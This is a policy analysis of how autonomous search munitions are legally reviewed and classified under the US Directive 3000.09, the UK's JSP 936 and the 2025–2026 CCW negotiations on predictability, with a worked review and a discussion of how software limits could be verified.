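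An attacker must cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, but a crew with no link to the munition will learn nothing after launch. A lawyer could conclude that this crew has broken no rule, because the duty to cancel covers only feasible precautions. That reasoning alone would reward a state for leaving out the link, so reviewers should also ask whether the designers could have included one.

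### The testing standard in Directive 3000.09

The main US rules, in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), require realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and uses practicable countermeasures, so trials on a range without decoys would probably fall short. The directive counts decoys, jamming and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure, so a munition that attacks a decoy may have failed even if its seeker worked perfectly. An attack on a civilian air-traffic radar that fits the target profile would be an "unintended engagement", because the commander did not intend to hit that radar.

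The Pentagon's directive contains no minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, though an under secretary oversees the setting of them. It requires the Pentagon to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting its military objectives, and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

A weapon that cannot keep to the time frame and area its commander and operator intend must stop or get more input from the operator. A munition without a link can only stop. This rule prevents a munition from straying outside the intended area, but it doesn't limit how large that area can be. A six-hour search of 5,000 km² complies if the commander intends it and the munition stays within those limits, however many lorries are there. A separate provision requires senior officials to verify, before formal development, that the weapon's design and planned use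 account for risks to objects that are not targets, such as these lorries.

The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 paper in which the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, with no fixed level of judgment for every situation. A separate Congressional Research Service note (2026) explains that a person must assess the environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. A crew can therefore satisfy the requirement without choosing the object the munition hits.

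### When lock-on after launch counts as semi-autonomous

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a given model. Harpy would be autonomous because it is sent to find any radar on its preset frequencies.

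A munition that locks on after launch can still be classed as semi-autonomous, but only if the crew uses procedures that maximise the chance that only the selected targets are in the "acquisition basket" when the seeker switches on. The basket is the area in which the seeker can find something to lock onto. The classification therefore depends partly on how the crew uses the munition.

Suppose a missile has a basket of 50 km² and a crew fires it at one ship in the open ocean, where other ships that fit the profile average 0.002 per km². If those ships are scattered at random, the chance that the basket contains none of them is about 90%. In a strait with ten times as many such ships per km², the chance is about 37%. The directive sets no minimum chance. A crew in the strait could argue that it had maximised the probability as far as circumstances allowed, even though another ship was probably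 in the basket.

Reacquisition makes this weakness worse because the test applies when the seeker activates. If the missile loses the ship and searches again five minutes later, other ships may have come within its reach, and the definition does not mention a second search. A cautious reviewer would repeat the test for each new search and treat the missile as autonomous if the crew's procedures covered only the first.

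Applied to other behaviour after launch, the definitions give these results:

| What the munition does after launch | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the operator's chosen ship again, with no other match within reach | Semi-autonomous | The target has not changed |
| Diverts to a second target that the operator chose before launch | Semi-autonomous | The operator selected both |
| Switches between tanks in a formation that the operator selected | Semi-autonomous | The operator selected the group |
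| Switches by mistake to a lorry outside the formation | Semi-autonomous, but a failure | The class depends on what the weapon is intended to attack |
| Loses its target and searches for anything that fits the profile | Autonomous | A type of target is not a specific group |
| Has that last behaviour as an optional mode | Autonomous for the purpose of review | Weapons with both kinds of mode need senior approval |

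The rule in the final row stops a developer from avoiding review by shipping a munition with its switching mode turned off but available. Commanders also need specific approval to modify a semi-autonomous weapon to act autonomously, or to use it that way.

### Senior review and the waiver

In the United States, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. This requirement exempts semi-autonomous weapons, supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or vessels against incoming attacks, and some non-lethal weapons. A munition that searches for a class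 of target to destroy is not exempt.

Before fielding, the officials must verify that the legal review is complete and that someone will monitor changes in the environment, data inputs and use. They must also confirm that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. Such a correction could stop a seeker from mistaking tankers for launchers, but each one also weakens the evidence from earlier tests.

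Senior officials must review a weapon again when its algorithms, missions, environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from those covered by the earlier approval. The directive does not define "substantially". An armed service can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, a panel drawn from the Pentagon's main offices, whether a weapon needs approval.

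The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver provision does not mention the testing rules or the armed services' separate duty to conduct legal reviews. On a plain reading, a munition with a waiver must still be tested and legally reviewed, but no senior official has to check that this happened. The directive does not define urgency and sets no time limit. Congress has since required each waiver to be reported to its defence committees within 30 days, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, according to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

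Outsiders know little about how the process works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive inadequate, cites a 2019 congressional finding that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review. When Human Rights Watch asked whether that had changed, a Pentagon official said he could not comment on individual systems. Breaking Defense (2023) reported a more favourable view among experts, who said the 2023 revision had turned a vague process into a usable procedure with a flowchart but had added no major new limits. Their view is therefore compatible with much of the criticism.

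### Pressure for faster approval

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that ordered an update of the directive also requires a yearly review, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The 90-day deadline for the update fell on 3 September, but as of November the 2023 text was still the latest public version.

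A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth, warning that a hasty revision could compress testing or limit human judgement. But Horowitz, who helped write the Biden administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum contained more continuity than change, and that policy should adapt as technology does. The revision's effect depends largely on details that have not been published. For example, if the Pentagon redefined "specific target group" to include a type of vehicle, many search munitions would no longer need senior review.

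A defence bill approved by a US Senate committee in June would put the review process into law and create a store of data on failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also require weapons to allow human supervision and intervention and to keep records of how they select targets. Read literally, the supervision and intervention requirement would rule out a munition that searches without a communications link. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon, and the Arms Control Association describes the bill's path as uncertain.

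Hegseth has already shortened the process for weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, under a memorandum of 28 September 2026, lawyers should finish a review within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and they must reuse one another's test results when they face the same threat. Hegseth reissued the guidance in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

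These rules do not cover munitions that search for ground targets. If the Pentagon extended them to these weapons, ten days might be enough for a lawyer with a complete file, but not for one who needed new captive flight tests. Reusing test results would also be riskier for a seeker used over new terrain.

### The British approach

The United Kingdom is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Military lawyers at a Ministry of Defence centre in Shrivenham conduct the country's Article 36 reviews, and the ministry does not publish the results.

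In November 2024 the ministry added JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a set of internal rules for all military uses of AI, from office software to weapons. The rules cover a system's whole life, including data, testing and use. Senior officers are responsible for compliance in their part of the ministry, and projects with greater ethical risk need approval at a higher level. JSP 936 does not replace the legal review.

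American officials consider who selects the target, while officials applying JSP 936 start with whether a system uses AI and how much risk it carries. A munition that only compares radio frequencies, as Harpy does, would need senior review in the United States. It might fall outside JSP 936 if officials did not count a fixed comparison as AI, although it would still need an Article 36 review. A drone that uses a neural network to follow a vehicle marked by its operator would be semi-autonomous under the US directive and exempt from senior review, but JSP 936 would apply to it.

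### A worked review

Suppose an army wants to buy a munition that searches for mobile missile launchers with an infrared camera. It covers 2 km² per minute for up to 20 minutes, so it can search up to 40 km². If it loses a launcher during the approach, an optional switching mode lets it attack the next vehicle that fits the target profile. It has no communications link after launch.

The reviewers ask where the army expects to use the munition, and the army says over farmland and around towns. The reviewers then ask the developer for raw recordings from captive flights, not just a summary, and for trials in which a launcher drives behind a building while similar civilian vehicles wait nearby. In this example, government policy allows the munition to attack a false target in no more than 5% of searches where the real target has gone. The reviewers require the 95% upper bound on that rate,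 not just the best estimate, to be within the limit.

| Matter | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 2 false acceptances in 5,000 km² | Approve searches of up to 20 minutes |
| Edges of towns | 9 false acceptances in 600 km² | Prohibit |
| Snow and fog | None | Prohibit until someone has tested it |
| Target switching | 4 switches to civilian vehicles in 60 staged losses | Remove the mode from the software |
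| Loss of satellite navigation | Drift measured for ten minutes | End the search after ten minutes without a signal |

The best estimate of the risk in a 40 km² search is 1.6% over farmland, with an upper bound of 4.9%, and 45% around towns, with an upper bound of 65%. Around towns, the munition could search for only about a minute before the upper bound on the risk passed 5%, so a shorter time limit would make it almost useless there.

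The munition switched to a wrong target in 7% of the trials staged to make it lose its original one, with an upper bound of about 15%. The reviewers require it to fly to a safe impact point when it loses its target, instead of switching. The army will miss some launchers as a result, but it can ask for the switching mode again with better evidence. About 300 staged losses without a wrong switch would lower the upper bound to 1% for scenes like those in the trials.

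The approval also requires the crew to check the area for civilian traffic within an hour of launch, and requires a commander who sends several munitions to consider the total risk. At the upper bound, four munitions searching four separate areas that contain no launcher have an 18% chance of at least one false-target attack.

A year later, the developer adds a new launcher to the target library. The reviewers had required another review after any change to the recognition software, so engineers run the old farmland recordings through the new version. The new version makes nine false acceptances instead of two, which raises the upper bound for a 20-minute search to 12%. The army can keep the old software, or accept the new version and limit searches to eight minutes. Moving the munition to a country with different lorries would also require a review, even with identical software, but changing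 the colour of the launch canister would not.

Under the US directive, this munition would count as autonomous even without its switching mode, because it searches for a type of target. The new launcher changes the target set, and the higher error rate is a good reason to call the change substantial.

### How much weight a national review can bear

*Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, SIPRI, 2017) found that only a small number of states were known to have a formal process for reviewing weapons, though others may review them informally. An exporting state could therefore approve a munition only for use over farmland, and a buyer could then use it in a city without ever reviewing it. The exporting state could reduce this risk by having the restriction built into the software, provided the buyer cannot remove it.

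States rarely publish the results of their legal reviews. They have a sound reason to withhold error rates, since an enemy could exploit a seeker's known mistakes, but this doesn't justify keeping the whole procedure secret. A state could publish the kinds of evidence it requires, which officials decide, and which changes lead to another review. US law now requires the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons to include information on legal reviews.

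Reviewers also depend on data from the developer, who wants to make the sale. Lawyers may not notice that the test images came from the same fields as the training images. The Pentagon's operational testing manual requires independent test data, which is a good remedy, but a small state may be unable to collect its own. It could at least obtain the raw recordings and have its own engineers count the mistakes. In the invented case, the farmland flights took only about 42 hours, so a buyer could repeat some of them.

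Conditions that require a new review work only if someone notices when they are met. In October 2026, GAO published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some at an early stage. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach staff the department's AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. If nobody monitors a search munition after approval, a new model of lorry could become common across the farmland without anyone asking for another review.

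## Predictability in the United Nations negotiations

A munition that passes one state's legal review may fail another's, because each state decides how well a crew must be able to predict what the munition will hit. States have tried to agree on a common standard under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) met in Geneva for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026 to draft elements of an international instrument. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block proposed text.

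### The limits in the December 2025 draft

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft as the talks went on. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand. A munition that searches for a target profile clearly fits. A munition that follows a marked vehicle but can pick another if it loses the first probably fits too, because the definition depends on what the weapon "can" do.

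The draft prohibits using such a weapon unless its users can foresee and limit what an attack will do, to the standard that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) sets for the situation. Whether a crew can use a munition that switches targets under this rule depends on the location. In open desert with only an enemy tank column nearby, the crew may not know which tank the munition will hit, but can anticipate that it will hit a tank. If the munition loses its target beside a motorway, the next object it matches could be a civilian lorry. The clause does not specify how confident the crew must be. A state that thinks existing law permits an attack would probably conclude that the clause does too.

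The draft also recommends limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group's 2023 report had already called for limits on target types, duration and scope. The draft sets no maximum duration or area, which is the same gap as in the US directive. It also has no separate limit on reacquisition, so a munition that lost its target early could keep searching until its time limit expired.

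The effect of the limit on engagements depends on what counts as an engagement, which the draft does not define. Suppose a munition locks onto a launcher, loses it behind a building and hits a different vehicle. If an engagement begins when the munition locks on, attacking the vehicle is its second engagement, and a limit of one would forbid the switch. If an engagement means a strike, a munition with one warhead can never exceed that limit. The draft also leaves unclear whether a crew that launches 50 such munitions has authorised one engagement or 50.

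Under another measure, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. Whether switching targets violates this measure depends on what the crew entered before launch. A munition assigned one marked vehicle changes its parameters if it turns to a different vehicle, but a munition assigned any launcher of a certain type can move from one such launcher to another without changing them. The measure is therefore stricter for crews that name a single target than for those that name a class. It would do more to restrain a munition that widened its own search area to follow a fleeing vehicle, though a designer could write the wider area into the mission file in advance and argue that a person had approved it.

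States should also ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it has a self-destruct or similar mechanism. A munition with no communications link would comply if it destroyed itself at the end of its flight, even though nobody could stop it from switching targets before then.

The last measure would confine a weapon to a defined perimeter and its use to "military objects". This would rule out a target profile for buses but still allow a profile for tanks that also matches some tractors, unless a state accepted that it must consider the seeker's errors when choosing a profile.

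The draft introduces all these measures with the word "should" and presents them as examples of how states can exercise human judgement and control. A state could leave one out and argue that it had achieved the same control in another way.

### When "predictable" entered and left the text

The December draft requires users to anticipate a weapon's effects, but it does not contain the words "predictable" or "reliable". *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that participants in an online consultation the following month noticed that previously agreed language on predictability, reliability and traceability was missing. The July draft restored predictability and reliability, which ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes as requirements in paragraph 39(c), along with explainability.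 The drafts' circulation dates come from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

| Version | Words on how the weapon functions |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | None of the four |
| 7 July 2026 | Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability |
| 3 September 2026 | "Reliable", "predictable" and "traceable" |
| Report adopted in September 2026 | None of the four, according to Human Rights Watch |

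Delegations argued over paragraph 39(c) on 3 September, before the final cut. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), is not an official record but shows the positions clearly. The United States preferred to delete the paragraph because of its terminology but was willing to work on the concepts. Israel supported deletion and objected especially to "traceable", saying it was unclear what standards the terms set or how they related to humanitarian law.

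Türkiye asked for a qualifier such as "reasonably" before "predictable", because absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for learning systems. Pakistan replied that it was not seeking absolute predictability and was open to qualifiers, but wanted to keep the word. Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru also wanted to keep the concepts.

A qualifier might have satisfied Türkiye and Pakistan, but not necessarily the United States or Israel. With about a day left, the chair set the paragraph aside for further work. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text contains no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The organisation blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text, but does not specify who insisted on removing these references.

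Losing these words may matter more for designers than for crews. A duty to anticipate effects applies to a particular attack, and a commander could claim to have met it by citing experience or a brochure. A duty to make the weapon's functions predictable would have given reviewers a reason to ask for the seeker's test results before anyone planned an attack. Human Rights Watch adds that references to design and development were removed from the final text. Their removal matters for target switching because designers decide whether a munition has a switching mode.

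### What states adopted in September 2026

The group formally adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September, although the talks ended early the next morning after the chair proposed to "stop the clock". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a blog post by Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, quotes the report's characterisation of these weapons in paragraph 25. It covers a combination of weapons and other components, "operating together", that can identify, select and engage a target without its human operator intervening, where the result is "loss of life".

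A munition that searches for a class of target fits this wording. The chair removed most of the doubt about this in a statement before adoption. According to a United Nations transcript, he distinguished a "specific group of targets", such as a formation that personnel have identified, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. A system that chooses within a class is still covered by the wording. The US directive makes a very similar distinction.

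The two approaches differ on optional and unintended behaviour. The US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon is intended to attack. The chair said that paragraph 25 does not depend on a system's purpose or primary function and that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing". On that reading, a munition designed to follow one marked tank would be covered if its software could also find and attack another tank by itself, even if the developer called reacquisition a backup mode. It is less clear whether a mistaken switch to a lorry outside the chosen formation shows a "capability" or only a fault.

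Paragraph 25 is narrower in another respect than a version provisionally agreed in November 2024. Congressional Research Service (2025) quotes that version as covering systems that could "identify and/or select" a target and then engage it. The 2026 wording covers only systems that can both identify and select a target. It would probably exclude a drone that only follows an object marked by its operator, but could include that drone if it loses the object and its software has to decide which of several vehicles is the right one.

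The blog post also points out that "operating together" replaced earlier language about functional integration. The chair thought the meaning was the same, but Sari doubts it, because sensors in a network may work with a weapon they were not designed for. Suppose a scout drone finds a new target and passes it to a munition already in flight. To predict what the munition will hit, the crew would have to know how both the scout drone and the munition recognise targets, and which drones will be in the network by then.

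Accounts of the adopted text describe the limits on use less precisely. Türkiye explained its reading of paragraph 36(d), on mission parameters, before adoption, so that limit was still in the text a few hours before the talks ended. In Türkiye's view, the paragraph does not prevent autonomous functions within parameters that a person has already authorised. On that reading, a target-switching mode enabled before launch would comply.

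Human Rights Watch's list of cuts does not include the limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements, which suggests that these limits survived in some form. At a meeting to prepare the Review Conference, the chair described the report as specifying how people exercise control and judgement (the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). He also said that it requires the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances to be understandable. Neither account quotes the clauses, so we cannot tell from them how much the wording changed.

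Negotiators did not keep the restriction to military targets in the form that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted. In August, the ICRC had objected that the July draft no longer limited the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. It contrasted these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use. A munition that searches for hours could hit the bus after it stopped being a lawful target, whereas a tank normally remains one.

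The restriction would therefore help most with long flights and delayed reacquisition. It would not protect a civilian radar that emits the same signal as a military one, because the seeker would misidentify it as belonging to the lawful class of targets the crew had chosen.

### Two more years of talks

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a legally binding treaty. Anews reports that states instead gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

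The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate negotiating mandate. It wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. The number of search munitions such a treaty would ban depends on what "unpredictable" means. If it means that the crew cannot name the individual object the munition will hit, the ban would cover most of them. The ICRC's August paper suggests a narrower meaning, because it links predictability to existing bans on indiscriminate weapons and attacks, which concern a weapon's effects. It might then be legal to release a munition over an isolated tank column but not over a busy port.

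Russia opposes new prohibitions. At the preparatory meeting, its delegate said that existing law fully applies to these weapons and that states should decide for themselves what forms human control takes. He also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. The United States also argues that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report carried by bdnews24 (2026). Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that both countries favour national guidelines and that the United States sought flexibility in the September text, including on human judgement.

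Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks, so these states are right that a crew cannot lawfully release a munition without regard to what it might hit. But the law does not prescribe how many captive flights a seeker needs or how long a munition may search for a lost target. Two states could therefore apply the same rule honestly and reach opposite decisions about the same munition. Austria made a similar point at the preparatory meeting when it warned against a "myriad of national approaches", and it argued that another mandate for discussion alone would not settle the outstanding issues.

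Support for a treaty has grown. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties. Those 70 make up about 55% of the CCW's 128 parties, but a majority cannot adopt a protocol if the others insist on consensus.

The UN General Assembly can decide by vote, and it adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, but its vote does not bind the states that develop these munitions. The supporters' best argument for staying with the CCW is that it includes Russia and the United States, which could easily stay out of a treaty negotiated elsewhere. However, staying with the CCW also means that either state can again remove a word such as "predictable".

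### What a predictability threshold would have to measure

Türkiye's objection to absolute predictability applies to ordinary weapons too. A gunner cannot tell exactly where an artillery shell will land, but knows roughly how widely shells scatter at that range and can use this to judge whether a village is too close to the target. Switzerland replied to those who wanted to delete paragraph 39(c) that states cannot comply with the law without predicting effects, for example to assess collateral damage. This requires knowing the possible outcomes and how likely they are, but not being certain about any one of them.

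A numerical threshold could still be set on the wrong probability. Suppose a crew fires a munition at ten identical tanks in open desert, and it has a 1% chance of attacking anything else. The crew could correctly guess which tank it will hit only about 10% of the time. Now suppose a crew fires at a warship near a ferry in a strait, and the munition has a 90% chance of hitting the warship and a 10% chance of hitting the ferry. A rule that required the crew to be at least 50% confident of which object will be hit would forbid the desert attack and allow the one in the strait. A 5% limit on the chance of attacking a false target would allow the desert attack and forbid the one in the strait, which fits the purpose of the law much better.

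Even under that limit, striking a decoy counts the same as striking a bus. To judge whether expected civilian harm is excessive, a commander needs to know how likely each kind of mistake is and how much harm it would do. Suppose the worst plausible mistake is a strike on a bus carrying 30 people. A 1% chance of killing everyone on board means 0.3 expected deaths. If there were too few tests to rule out a 10% chance, expected deaths could be as high as 3.

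This suggests that a workable definition of "adequately predictable" is that the remaining uncertainty is too small to change the decision. If a commander would accept 0.3 expected deaths to destroy a launcher but not 3, the munition is not predictable enough for that attack. It is predictable enough if the launcher is about to fire on a city and the commander could lawfully accept either figure. This fits Spazian and colleagues' view that predictability varies with the circumstances.

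Such a standard would also answer part of the US criticism. The United States wanted the text to make clear that measures such as testing and understanding a weapon's limitations serve compliance with humanitarian law. Pakistan, Ireland and Switzerland were willing to consider this, but Switzerland pointed out that these measures may also be useful for other purposes. Avoiding attacks on friendly troops is one such purpose.

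A standard tied to each decision is open to abuse because the attacker applies it. A commander who wants to launch can overrate the target's value or understate the uncertainty, and outsiders would struggle to prove bad faith. A fixed number is easier to check, but states would have to agree on it, and it can look stricter than it is. For example, a limit of 1% per flight allows an average of ten false-target attacks in 1,000 flights. States could combine the two by setting a ceiling on the false-target risk over a whole operation and requiring a stricter judgement wherever a mistake could kill many people.

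Either standard would also have to specify the conditions under which the prediction must hold. On 3 September, a representative of Nottingham University proposed defining predictability as reliably anticipating a weapon's behaviour "under foreseeable conditions of use". A state that sends a munition to a new region can foresee that its seeker may perform worse there. If the state could still call the region unforeseeable, the definition would excuse the failures that recognition experiments found on unfamiliar ground.

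### Checking limits that are in software

The limits in the GGE's drafts are mostly settings in a file, which are harder to inspect than the number of missile launchers or the size of a warhead. The same munition could have a search area of 5 km² in the morning and 500 km² in the afternoon, and its crew could enable target switching with a single line before launch. The December draft does not provide for inspections. It encourages states to exchange information voluntarily about how they conduct legal reviews, and leaves investigations to each state's internal procedures. Before the report's adoption, Türkiye stated that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data.

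Demonstrations would let foreign observers see how a munition behaves without needing its source code. They could watch it lose its target among similar vehicles and see what it does next. But the host state would supply the munition and could install a stricter version of the software for the demonstration. The software might even apply tighter limits only when the munition's position matches the test range. A successful demonstration therefore shows that the munition can respect a limit, but is weak evidence that it will do so in war.

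States could make it harder to substitute different software after a review by exchanging hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A state could deposit the hash of its reviewed software without revealing the software. Inspectors could later choose munitions from a depot and check that the hashes match. They would need a trustworthy way to read each munition's memory, since a program could be written to report the expected hash. Matching hashes would show only that the software was unchanged, so somebody would still have to test whether it kept the munition within the limits. The mission file, which contains the search area and time limit, is also different for every flight.

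Inspectors could check a random sample of mission files after the fighting. Suppose a force has launched 1,000 munitions and 100 of the mission files broke an agreed limit. A sample of 30 files would have only about a 4% chance of missing all 100. If only ten files broke the limit, the same sample would miss them all about 74% of the time, and inspectors would need about 260 files for a 95% chance of finding one. They would also have to match files to the serial numbers of used munitions, so that the state could not withhold the files that broke the limit. Few states would open these records to an enemy, but some might show them to a neutral body after an incident. Pakistan had this kind of use in mind when it defended the term "traceable", arguing that it could not see how to ensure accountability without traceability.

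Physical limits are much easier to verify. A munition that flies at 60 m/s and carries fuel for 20 minutes cannot hit anything more than 72 km from its launcher in still air, whatever its software permits. Inspectors could measure the tank and the engine's fuel consumption without seeing any code. They could also check the number of warheads and whether the munition has an antenna through which a person could call off an attack. A treaty that capped flight time for munitions without such an antenna would limit how long they could search for a lost target. A munition with a small tank could still hit the wrong lorry in its first minute of flight, and armed forces would object that the cap also reduces the munitions' range.

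No physical feature limits target type in the same way, because a camera and processor that can recognise a tank can usually be trained to recognise a bus. Investigators may be able to find out which objects a munition searched for only if it fails to explode and its software is readable, as reportedly happened in Zaporizhzhia. A state that expects the enemy to recover its munitions has a good military reason to encrypt their software, and encryption would also hide any breach of an agreed limit on targets.
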